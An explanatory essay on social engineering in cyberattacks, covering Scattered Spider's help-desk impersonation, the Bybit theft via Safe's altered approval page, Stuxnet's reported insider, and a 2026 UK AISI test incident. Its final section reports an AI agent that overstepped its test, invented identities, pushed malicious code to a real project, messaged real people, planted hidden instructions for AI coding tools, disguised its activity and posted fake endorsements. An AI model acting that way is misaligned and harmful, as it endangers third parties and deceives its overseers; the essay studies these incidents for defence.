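The main official source is *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with Canadian, Australian and British agencies. They revised it on 29 July 2025, drawing on FBI investigations as recent as June of that year. The 2023 text already described the group posing as IT staff when contacting employees and persuading help desks to reset passwords or authentication tokens. The revision describes in more detail how callers posing as employees convinced help desks to give out sensitive information and to move an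 employee's authentication to a device the group controlled. It also reports that Scattered Spider had moved from broad phishing to targeted operations that often take several calls, with the earlier calls used to gather information needed for the last.

In the advisory's discussion of privilege escalation, the agencies write that the group gains higher rights by contacting employees through internal communication tools and by social engineering. A different group did roughly the same thing in the second round at Twitter, five years earlier. Yet the advisory's ATT&CK table for Privilege Escalation lists a technical method, changing the settings that decide whose logins an organisation trusts, and omits the manipulation of employees.

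The group also deceives people at points that the Twitter and Salesforce cases don't reach. It has persuaded mobile phone companies to transfer a victim's number to its own SIM card, which involves deceiving someone who works for neither the target nor its IT supplier. After a break-in, its members frequently join calls where the target's security team discusses the intrusion, probably to find out how the team is hunting for them. The security team is then deceived about who else is on the line.

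Scattered Spider can also get in without a phone call. According to the same advisory, the group sometimes buys employees' credentials on criminal marketplaces or enters through a service provider that has access to several possible targets. A company that hardened its help desk would close one of at least three ways in.

It should still harden the help desk, but the advisory's recommendations on this are weaker than its description of the problem. The agencies recommend phishing-resistant authentication, which blocks several of the group's other methods. But that protection fails if a help-desk worker moves an employee's authentication to a new device at a caller's request. The agencies also recommend training against fraudulent calls, but their list includes no procedure for checking a caller's identity before a reset, although the advisory points readers to separate British guidance. MITRE's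 advice to confirm such requests through a second channel fits this attack better. It would also have exposed the false IT callers at Twitter and at the Salesforce customers, if employees had followed it under pressure.

The advisory indicates that help-desk impersonation was in use in the summer of 2025, when the agencies revised the 20-month-old document and expanded their account of the method. Google's analysts wrote that same summer that attackers were increasingly targeting IT support staff to gain initial access. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. MITRE's entry on Impersonation, last modified in May 2026, includes Scattered Spider's help-desk resets and its use of Microsoft Teams to pose as internal support, but it relies on reports from 2025 or earlier for these examples. They record what the group has done and can't establish how often anyone is doing it now.

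## Deceived at the last approval: the Bybit theft of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, employees of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. The approval gave hackers control of one wallet, from which they took about $1.5 billion. The hackers had deceived a software developer at Safe, the company that supplied the web page on which the employees checked the transfer, and then altered that page. Staff at Twitter and at the Salesforce customers had received phone calls, but investigators describe no call to the Bybit employees and no message asking them for anything.

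Most of what we know comes from investigators the two companies hired. Bybit hired the security firms Sygnia and Verichains and published their findings on 26 February. Safe hired Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, and published a preliminary report on 6 March. Both companies had reputations to protect, and Bybit stressed that its experts had found no sign of a break-in on its systems. But Safe's report matches the findings of Bybit's experts on the point most damaging to Safe, that the attack began with Safe's developer.

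Several organizations also attribute the theft to North Korea. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) calls the activity "TraderTraitor" but gives no evidence for the attribution. Safe and Mandiant named the same group, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). So did the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), in which eleven states track breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. MSMT's October 2025 report has the fullest official account of the deceptions, though much of it rests on information from member states that outsiders can't check.

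### What multi-signature approval is for

The private key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet is a long secret number, and anyone who has it can spend what is in the wallet. No bank can reverse the payment, so a company could lose everything in the wallet through one stolen key or one dishonest employee.

Multi-signature approval divides this power among several people, each with a separate key, and requires a set number of them to sign before money can move. A company might hand out five keys and require signatures from any three. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, enforces the rule by releasing funds only after it verifies enough valid signatures. A thief then has to steal three keys, or corrupt or fool three people.

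Bybit used this arrangement for a cold wallet, which a company keeps offline except when it moves funds. At least three people had to sign, according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The signers saw and approved proposed transactions through Safe's web page.

### Seventeen days, from the developer to the signers

MSMT reports that early in February, one of the hackers gathered information about Safe and examined the address of the wallet they later emptied. It seems they had already chosen Bybit and were looking for a way to reach it.

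On 4 February the hackers got malicious code running on a Safe developer's Mac. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, which summarises Sygnia's findings, reports that the developer had downloaded a software project with the name of a stock-investment simulator. MSMT believes the hackers probably posed as recruiters and presented the code as a job test. The details remain uncertain because the hackers later deleted the malware and the command history from the laptop, and Safe warned of gaps in its reconstruction, as heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* notes. The recruiter story is plausible because the same group had posed as a recruiter to an employee of Ginco, the wallet supplier of the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, before stealing about $308 million from that exchange in May 2024.

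The hackers used the developer's laptop to get active session tokens for Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Safe hosted its systems. These tokens show that a user has already logged in, so they let the hackers in without passing multi-factor authentication. The hackers were inside Safe's cloud account from 5 February and kept to the developer's working hours to avoid standing out.

On 19 February, at 15:29:25 UTC, the attackers replaced a script that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. Richardson (2025) quotes this time from Verichains in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*. *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper on tracing laundered cryptocurrency, dates the intrusion into Safe's cloud to 19 February. That is probably a mix-up with the script replacement, since the forensic accounts place the intrusion two weeks earlier.

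The new script left the website working normally except when Bybit was about to move funds out of its cold wallet, so the hackers had to wait for Bybit to do so. According to *RiskTagger*, the malicious code ran at 14:13:35 UTC on 21 February, just under 47 hours after the hackers replaced the original script. The signers saw a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet with the hackers' own code. The hackers could then move the assets out without any further signature from Bybit. Most of what they stole was ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

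Two minutes after the malicious transaction, someone uploaded clean versions of the script to Safe's storage. But browsers keep copies of the files they load, and *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that Sygnia found the altered script in the caches of all three signers' browsers. This is good evidence that the signers saw a false display, because it came from their browsers and does not depend on Safe's account of its own systems.

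Cryptocurrency firms had blocked payments to the Twitter hackers' addresses. The FBI asked for the same help after the Bybit theft and published a list of addresses, but this did much less to limit the total loss. MSMT reports that the thieves had converted all of the money into ordinary currency by September 2025. "All" is probably too strong, since Bybit (2026) announced in August 2026 that about $48.4 million had been recovered and about $30.5 million frozen, though together these are only about 5% of the loss.

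### Why several signers gave no protection

The theft succeeded because the signers did not know what they were approving. The attackers did not break the cryptography of multi-signature approval. Every signature was genuine, and the contract followed its rules.

If each of three signers has a 1 in 10 chance of approving a bad transaction, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it with probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. This is the benefit a company hopes to get from adding signers. But at Bybit the signers saw the same altered page, so their mistakes had a common cause. If nobody looks at anything other than the page, the chance that every signer approves is close to 1, whether there are three signers or thirty.

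Some independent checking offers limited protection. If each of the three signers has a 50% chance of checking the transaction somewhere else, and each decides separately, the chance that none does so is 0.5³, or one in eight. The chance is higher if they tend to make the same choice, and colleagues who follow the same procedure, in a company where the page has always been right, are likely to skip the check together.

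The Bybit signers also had a second screen to look at, on their hardware wallets, the small devices that hold their keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without checking the full details there, and The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) raises the question of how several people could have been fooled at that point. They may have been careless. Another possible explanation is that these devices can show a smart contract operation as technical data that means little to most people, and it is hard to stay alert to an unreadable string when the page beside it looks right.

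Investigators made a related mistake at first. In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, the security researcher samczsun recalls thinking it likely that the hackers had compromised the signers themselves and put malware on their machines. This was a natural guess, because multi-signature approval is meant to force an attacker to deal with several people separately. The hackers had instead compromised the one supplier that all the signers relied on. samczsun writes that nobody had considered an attack this sophisticated, but the industry seems to have had some warning. In July 2024, the Indian exchange WazirX lost $230 million from a wallet that needed three signatures from its own staff and one from its custody provider, Liminal. That October, security researchers suggested that someone had altered the underlying requests, so that the signers approved a change to the contract when they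 thought they were approving a transfer. Their explanation was speculative, but it described almost exactly what happened at Bybit four months later.

Checks that bypass the page would have addressed the problem. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests simulating a transaction before signing it, reading its raw data and delaying large withdrawals. It describes the script as changing the destination of the money, but the more technical accounts agree that the signers gave up control of the wallet and the money left afterwards. A delay triggered by the size of a withdrawal might therefore never have applied to the operation they signed. Delaying any change to the wallet's controlling code would have been more useful, if somebody had used the time to examine the change.

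For ordinary payments in Europe, the code that authorises a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes going further for cryptocurrency, with independent signing systems that would work out the effects of the exact data to be signed and compare them with what the customer intended, without relying on what any page displays. This would remove the shared cause of the signers' mistake, provided that the attacker hasn't also altered the record of what the customer intended.

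### The theft in ATT&CK

The table classifies each step by its result, as the one for Twitter did.

| Date | Step | Person deceived | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Hackers study Safe and the target wallet | Nobody | Reconnaissance |
| 4 February | Developer runs the hackers' code | Safe's developer | Initial Access (to Safe) and Execution |
| From 5 February | Hackers use stolen session tokens in Safe's cloud account | Nobody | Credential Access and Lateral Movement |
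| 19 February | Hackers replace the script behind the approval page | Nobody | Initial Access (to Bybit, through its supplier) |
| 21 February | Signers approve the misrepresented transaction | Three Bybit signers | Privilege Escalation |
| 21 February | Hackers move the assets out | Nobody | Impact |
| Two minutes later | Hackers restore the clean script | Nobody | Stealth |

Initial Access appears twice because there were two victims. The hackers broke into Safe first. For Bybit, the break-in was the altered script, which put the hackers' code into its signers' browsers. An analyst working only for Bybit would start the story with a technical event on 19 February and miss the developer.

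Privilege Escalation is the most debatable label, because the signers did not raise anybody's rights on a computer network. But they gave the hackers a power over the wallet that two weeks inside Safe's cloud had not, which is what the tactic is meant to capture. In that sense the approval resembles the second round of calls at Twitter, where the hackers also had access already but needed someone with greater rights.

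The second deception depended on the first. The developer's mistake gave the hackers the tokens, which gave them access to the script, and they used the script to put a false transaction on Safe's genuine website. A fake copy of the site would have been much less effective, because the signers would have had to visit the wrong address. The theft was therefore an interleaved attack, with human steps on 4 and 21 February and about two weeks of purely technical work between them.

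Deceiving the developer would have been easier to replace than deceiving the signers. The hackers needed a way into Safe's systems, but another employee or a software flaw might have provided one. MSMT mentions that at least one other North Korean group had researched weaknesses that would let it manipulate Safe's page, which suggests that a route without the developer was at least worth looking for. Getting enough valid signatures was much harder to avoid. The hackers could have tried to steal the signers' keys instead, but they would have had to steal several, and Bybit required multiple signatures to protect against that.

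### Is a person misled by a screen manipulated?

Analysts agree that the hackers tricked the signers, but they classify the trick differently. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), a study of three large thefts, lists both "interface manipulation" and social engineering as the way in and doesn't separate the developer's part from the signers'. Wiz's *Bybit Hack* (2025), an entry in a security company's incident database, records a compromised user as the initial access and a supply-chain attack as the impact, but has no label for the deception of the signers.

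There is a reasonable case that nobody manipulated the Bybit signers. If someone tampers with an aircraft's altimeter and the pilot flies too low, we would normally call it sabotage, because the pilot used sound judgement on a false reading. The signers were in much the same position. Nobody frightened them, hurried them or won their confidence, and even a colleague immune to persuasion would have approved the transfer if they had relied on the same page.

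The comparison works for the signers' reasoning, but it leaves out what the hackers were trying to do. They wrote the script to make a few particular people believe something false and act on it. If they had phoned each signer, posed as Safe's support staff and read out the same false details, most analysts would readily call it social engineering. It would be odd to drop the label because the details appeared on a web page instead. ATT&CK doesn't require a conversation either, since MITRE lists forged sender details on an email as a form of social engineering.

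So the approval counts as social engineering in the broad sense, which requires only deception, but not as manipulation in the narrower sense, which requires working on someone's wishes, fears or trust in another person. The narrower sense is useful for identifying which skills the hackers needed. On 4 February, if MSMT is right, they needed a convincing recruiter, whereas on 21 February they needed a programmer who knew Safe's page well and no skill in persuasion.

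If the signers were manipulated, an analyst using the Unified Kill Chain has to record its social engineering phase twice, the second time after credential access and lateral movement. In ATT&CK, the analyst would also label the approval Social Engineering, which falls under Stealth. Manipulation would then appear both at the start of the attack and when Bybit lost control of its money.

If they were not, the approval is at most a case of ATT&CK's User Execution. Manipulation then ends with the developer, 17 days before the loss, and the case looks like a technical intrusion that began with a deceptive message. Someone counting manipulations across many incidents would record one here instead of two, at the stage where most people already expect it.

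Under both answers the signing is a human step, because the hackers could not use the wallet until several people had approved the transaction. But the label could lead a company to the wrong defence. If it classifies the approval as social engineering, it may train staff to spot suspicious callers and messages, which might have helped Safe's developer but would not have helped the signers. If it classifies the approval as a purely technical failure, it may leave the whole problem to its supplier, although Bybit's own signers were the last people who could have compared the page with the transaction.

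## A recruited insider inside a cyber operation: Stuxnet

The employees whom attackers deceived at Twitter, Salesforce's customers, Safe and Bybit thought they were doing their jobs. Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, may have got inside with the help of a man who knew he was working for an intelligence service. Foreign governments worried about the plant because enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at higher enrichment, a nuclear weapon. Most experts think the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, though neither country has acknowledged it.

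Researchers have been able to study the software in detail since a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. The human side is much less certain, because most reporting on it comes from unnamed intelligence sources.

### What the software did to the centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms needed for fuel or a bomb from the heavier ones. At Natanz, industrial controllers (small computers that operate machinery) ran the valves and motors. Stuxnet changed the programs on controllers made by the German company Siemens.

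*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks in the code. In the earlier one, which someone uploaded to a virus-checking website in 2007, the malware closed valves so that gas kept flowing into groups of centrifuges but could not get out, and the rising pressure strained their rotors. The malware also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room showed the plant running as usual.

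The later attack, from 2009, raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, slowed them towards a standstill before speeding them up again. Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, but Langner found that it only suspended the plant's own control program, so any screen would have kept showing the old speed.

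He thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out slowly and leave Iran's engineers with failures they could not explain. The code partly supports this. The pressure attack monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped short of a catastrophe, and the speed attack left the plant's protection system running, although the attackers already had code that could interfere with it.

The usual estimate that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), an assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank. The assessment draws on quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects the plant. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, something went badly wrong in one section of the plant, and Iran disconnected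 11 of that section's 18 cascades, groups of 164 linked centrifuges. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, more than the frequent breakages of this model would explain.

The numbers in the code fit this model of centrifuge, including its normal running frequency of 1,064 hertz and a peak of 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which its aluminium rotor would fly apart. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment that Stuxnet looks for, and they considered a batch of badly made centrifuges another possible cause. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation". By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) wrote, without that caution, that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Two years later, Langner still considered the real effect unclear because nobody outside knew how many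 controllers Stuxnet had infected.

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged in November 2010 that enemies had used software to create problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The plant produced more low-enriched uranium in the months after the breakages than before them, though still far less than its centrifuges could in theory have made.

### Reaching a plant with no internet connection

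The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the attackers could not send Stuxnet to them directly. A 2011 dossier by the security company Symantec explains that engineers typically program such controllers from Windows computers that are also kept off the network, so someone had to carry the software to them. The dossier suggests that the attackers infected a "willing or unknowing third party", perhaps a contractor, or an insider. This scenario, which the analysts label as speculation based on the malware's technical features, covers both a recruited insider and a deceived employee.

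The earliest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files, which engineers use to configure Siemens controllers, according to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*. Langner concludes that somebody had to install it on a machine or pass on a USB stick with such a file. The file had no effect unless someone opened it in the Siemens engineering software.

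The later version could spread by itself over local networks and USB sticks. It used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and stolen digital certificates made parts of it look like legitimate software. Langner infers that the attackers could no longer infect authorised staff's computers directly, or that they could not reach the firms that set up the motor system.

Symantec could trace part of Stuxnet's route because each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through. It traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. At one organisation, the same USB stick had been used in three computers. At another, the first infection came 12 hours after the attackers finished building that version. Clock errors are possible, but if the time is right, the attackers already had a quick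 way to reach that organisation. The records don't show whether it involved a person.

Stuxnet's route from there to Natanz is also inferred. Langner believes that contractors carried it in on laptops and USB sticks, past guards who had no reason to stop them. Albright and colleagues suggest that plant staff may have brought it in after using infected personal computers. In both accounts, the people carrying it did not know they were doing so.

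Accounts also differ on how the malware got out. In a popular account, a programming error let it jump from an infected controller to an engineer's laptop and then onto the internet. Langner rejects this because an infected controller holds the part of Stuxnet that does the damage but not the part that spreads. He thinks contractors took it to their other clients, who passed it on through their own contractors and remote connections. Symantec also attributes the wider spread to contact between partner organisations. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

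Stuxnet's ability to spread by itself gave the attackers a substitute for a carrier they could direct, but it also made the malware much easier to find. The 2007 version looked almost like an ordinary Siemens project file, and no antivirus company understood it at the time. The later version exploited unpatched flaws, which drew researchers' attention within about a year.

### What journalists have reported about the agent

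In September 2019 Yahoo News reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. According to the Times of Israel, the story relied on four unnamed intelligence sources, one of whom called the agent the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz. The recruit posed as a mechanic from a cover company, according to Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel* reports that he first supplied information that helped the developers aim the code at the plant, and later either loaded the malware from a USB stick or infected the system of an engineer there. The Jerusalem Post got no comment from Mossad or from former Israeli and American agents for its article *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's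 nuke program*.

In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the AIVD recruited him in 2005, that he did business in Iran and that he had an Iranian wife with family there. De Volkskrant spoke to dozens of people, including 19 who work for the two Dutch intelligence services. This is a broader base than four sources, but the newspaper had itself reported on the Dutch role in 2019, when it too believed the agent was Iranian. The 2024 article therefore corrects earlier reporting more than it independently confirms it. Because the earlier reporting got the agent's nationality wrong despite several well-placed sources, the remaining details also need caution.

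Accounts differ on how van Sabben delivered the malware. De Volkskrant concluded that Stuxnet most probably came in through a water pump rather than on a USB stick, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. SecurityWeek quotes Langner's reply that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, head of the CIA at the time, would not confirm the pump story because the information is still classified. The 2019 account is easier to believe on the technical evidence, since the 2007 version needed an infected project file and somebody to open it. The two accounts could be reconciled if the pump was van Sabben's reason for being in the building, but that is a guess.

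Reports also disagree about when he died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates. It was two weeks after the attack according to SecurityWeek, and two years after it according to DutchNews.nl and Computable. The later date would put his death close to when the attackers turned to software that could spread without him, but none of these reports shows that the two are connected.

No government has confirmed any of this. Members of the Dutch parliament asked the interior minister, De Jonge (2024), for a timeline of the mission and whether the AIVD had known about Stuxnet. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, ministers declined to discuss what they had told the prime minister, citing a duty of secrecy. The CIVD, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services in private, held an extra meeting on the case on 18 January 2024 and saw no reason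 to ask further questions, according to its *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten*. These responses are compatible with the newspaper's story and also with a weaker one. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, Wouter Scherpenisse concludes that active participation by the AIVD "cannot be stated with certainty".

Even if de Volkskrant is right about van Sabben, he probably did not destroy the 1,000 centrifuges. That estimate concerns an attack on rotor speed in the winter of 2009 to 2010, whereas his mission was in 2007, when the known version of Stuxnet closed valves. Erasmus School of Law's summary of the newspaper's account conflates the two attacks, attributing the destruction of a thousand centrifuges to the closing of valves. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says only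 that the valve attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. An agent who supplied plant information would still have contributed indirectly to the later version.

### Where the agent fits in the staged models

Two tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK matrix for industrial control systems have no equivalent in the Enterprise matrix. Inhibit Response Function means stopping safety and protection systems from working, and Impair Process Control means interfering with the physical process. The table combines the reported human steps with the technical ones.

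| Step | Person involved | Cyber kill chain | ATT&CK for industrial control systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch service recruits an agent (reported, 2005) | A willing agent | None | None |
| Agent passes on information about the plant (reported) | The same agent | Reconnaissance (1) | None |
| Developers put the malware in a project file | Nobody | Weaponization (2) | None |
| Somebody brings it into the plant | The agent in 2007 (reported); probably unwitting contractors or staff later | Delivery (3) | Initial Access |
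| Malware runs on an engineering computer and reaches the controllers | An unwitting engineer, if one opened the file | Exploitation (4) and Installation (5) | Execution, Persistence and Lateral Movement |
| Malware hides the sabotage from the control room | Deceived operators | Actions on objectives (7) | Evasion |
| Malware closes valves or changes rotor speeds | Nobody | Actions on objectives (7) | Inhibit Response Function, Impair Process Control and Impact |

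Stuxnet could carry out its sabotage without command and control, the kill chain's sixth phase. The later version could contact the attackers' servers from ordinary computers, but the malware contained everything needed for the sabotage because the attackers expected the key machines to be offline. When Iran cut the connection to those servers in August 2010, Stuxnet kept running. Hutchins and colleagues argued that blocking any one phase stops an attack, but Stuxnet could still cause damage with this phase blocked.

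The kill chain has no phase for recruitment. The attackers may have researched van Sabben as others research email addresses, which would count as reconnaissance, but recruiting him would not. The industrial matrix has long begun at Initial Access, so it leaves out everything the attackers prepared beforehand. It does list removable media as a way in, but an analyst would apply that label both to a USB stick carried by a spy and to one that an engineer had unknowingly infected at home.

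A reasonable explanation for the gap is that MITRE builds its catalogue mainly from behaviour that defenders can find traces of in their systems, and a meeting between an intelligence officer and an engineer leaves no trace on a plant's computers. Even so, the human operation that reportedly started two years before the sabotage appears in the table's ATT&CK column only as a single entry, Initial Access.

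### A recruited insider and a deceived employee

Deceived employees, like those at Twitter, would have stopped if they had learned the truth. A recruited insider knows the truth and helps anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to maintain a false story. The insider can also report back, wait for a good moment and return.

Some defences that work against deception fail against a recruited insider. Calling back on a known number exposes a false help-desk caller, but a recruited insider will confirm the request. Training people to recognise manipulation doesn't stop someone who is knowingly helping the attacker, and a security key doesn't stop insiders from signing in as themselves. A company or plant has to limit what one trusted person can do alone, for instance by inspecting every device that a contractor brings in, or by having a second person present when somebody changes a controller. Inspection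 is a good place to start because it would also help against unwitting carriers.

Recruitment is also slower and riskier for the attacker. Two years reportedly passed between van Sabben's recruitment and the sabotage, and an agent can refuse, reveal the operation or die. Few groups have an intelligence service to recruit for them, though criminals can bribe an employee.

Van Sabben may not fit the category neatly. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports de Volkskrant's finding that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation or the nature of the virus. On this account he knowingly worked for the AIVD but did not know what he was delivering, so his own side had deceived him, or at least withheld information from him. If he entered under a cover company, as in the 2019 story, his access was not entirely legitimate either, because someone at the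 plant must have believed the company was genuine. He was a recruited insider in the loose sense, but he was also used to deceive the staff who admitted him.

Langner wrote in 2013 that "insiders who unwittingly help to deploy a cyber weapon" matter much more than the few with malicious intentions. That judgement fits 2009 and 2010 better than 2007, if the later reporting on the agent is correct.

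### Persuasion, cyber or weapons

Stuxnet is a cyber operation if classified by its main means, as some writers classify AI takeover scenarios. Software did the damage, and the reported agent did not need to touch a centrifuge. The label is fair, but it could easily lead a reader to conclude that better network security would have kept Stuxnet out. Langner cites air gaps, antivirus software and patching as responses that show people had misunderstood the attack.

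Stuxnet would fall under weapons if classified by its target, but only because that target was part of a nuclear programme. The attackers were holding back another state's programme, whereas the concern in a takeover scenario is that AI systems obtain or use weapons. A category that covers both sabotaging a centrifuge and stealing a bomb would be too broad to guide defences.

The hardest question to settle is which step was decisive. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested Stuxnet on a working centrifuge cascade filled with real uranium gas, and that criminals and terrorists therefore could not copy the attack. The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of a secret plant. Neither the testing nor acquiring that knowledge is persuasion or hacking in the usual sense, though a human source may have provided some of the knowledge.

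Delivery depended on a person carrying the malware across the air gap, because the attackers had no other known way to reach the controllers. That person did not have to be recruited or persuaded. Contractors probably carried in the later version without knowing it, on laptops they would have brought to Natanz anyway. Stuxnet is therefore a persuasion case at most for 2007, and only if recruitment counts as persuasion. The reports don't say whether van Sabben agreed out of conviction, for money or for some other reason.

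## An AI agent that tried to manipulate a software maintainer: the UK AISI test of July 2026

In the attacks on Twitter, Salesforce's customers, Bybit and Natanz, people decided whom to deceive or recruit, but in July 2026 an AI agent made that decision. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps with little supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, was testing how well agents could break into simulated networks. One agent submitted malicious code to a real software project on the internet and invented people to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it.

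Most of the evidence comes from the institute, which set up the test, and from Anthropic, the company that made the model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* appeared on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and both organisations published longer analyses on 23 October. Each organisation reports things that embarrass it, which makes its account more credible. The institute has asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the case independently, and was still sharing transcripts with METR in October. A separate agreement between METR and Anthropic covers incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations, but not this one.

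### The test and the count

The institute tests agents on cyber ranges, which are networks that imitate a real organisation's systems. The agent has to find a protected piece of data, called the flag. In July the institute was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

Two of the institute's choices shaped what followed. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure everything the models could do. Ordinary customers don't get the models without these filters.

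In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (about 3%), and the other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs.

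These percentages are less reliable than they look because most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by one agent. The runs also weren't fully separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. At least some of the nine Mythos 5 runs therefore built on an earlier one, so we can't treat them as nine independent decisions to go after real people.

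The institute noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code change within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked.

### From a failed challenge to a stranger's project

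According to Anthropic, the instructions wrongly described the intended route to the flag as off limits, which made the challenge very hard or even impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. It searched the site for a project from which that machine might be downloading software, and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

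If the project had accepted the agent's code and the machine had then downloaded it, the agent would have gained a foothold in the test network. An attack that reaches its target through something the target relies on is called a supply-chain attack. The thieves who robbed Bybit used one when they went through Safe, which Bybit did rely on. The agent had only guessed that the machine relied on the project, so if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would presumably have endangered the project's real users without bringing the agent any closer to the flag.

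The effort lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. The agent researched the project's maintainers, got past GitHub's sign-up checks and opened accounts under several invented identities. It then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. Anyone can usually propose a change to a public project, but only people with the right permissions can merge it into the software.

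While the request was open, the agent also sent messages and files directly to real people to get them to run malicious code, and it planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. Someone then publicly questioned the code change. According to Constantin, the agent protested that the warning was unfair, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

The agent then used its accounts to post false endorsements. One account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when the agent used up its allotted time, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

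Because almost nothing the agent did succeeded, the table classifies each step by its apparent purpose, where the earlier tables used the result.

| Step | Target | Outcome | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the maintainers | Nobody yet | The agent knew whom to approach | Reconnaissance |
| Inventing identities | GitHub's sign-up checks | Several working accounts | Resource Development |
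| Submitting the malicious change | The maintainer | Refused | Initial Access |
| Sending messages and files | Other real people | No known harm | Initial Access |
| Planting hidden instructions | AI coding tools | No known harm | Execution |
| Rewriting earlier activity | Anyone checking the account | The suspicion remained | Stealth |
| Posting false endorsements | The maintainer | Refused again | Initial Access |

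The agent first sought a foothold in someone else's project, so Initial Access here refers to that project, not the test network. As in the Bybit case, the attack had two intended victims.

### Why the agent turned to people

The agent needed a person's approval to merge the code. It began with the technical work it had been given, and no maintainer was involved until the pull request. UK AISI describes the fake identities as a way of getting the code approved.

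The approval resembled the Bybit signers' because one act by an authorised person would have given an outsider's code a trusted position. But the Bybit signers saw a false description of what they were signing, whereas the maintainer and anyone else could read the proposed code itself. Someone outside the project who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The invented reviewers could only give the maintainer a reason to stop checking the code.

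The agent seems to have needed the approval to get into that project, because the published accounts describe no way around it. It tried other ways to get its code run, but none worked. Some developers let AI tools work on their projects, and a tool that followed the agent's hidden instructions might have run the code without the agent having to persuade anyone. The agent also sent direct messages asking people to run code themselves, which would have bypassed the project's review.

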